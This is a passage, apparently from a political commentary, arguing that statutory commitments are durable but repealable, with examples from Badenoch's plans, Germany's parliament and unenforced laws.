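A commitment that any majority can undo is still worth something, because repeal usually takes time and a public vote. Badenoch has had to tell voters her plan well before she can carry it out, and they can reject it at the next election, whereas a government can quietly drop a voluntary target without giving them that warning. Still, these laws are easier to repeal than their advocates would like. Germany's parliament abolished its trigger less than five years after creating it. A hostile president can also leave a law in place and stop enforcing it.
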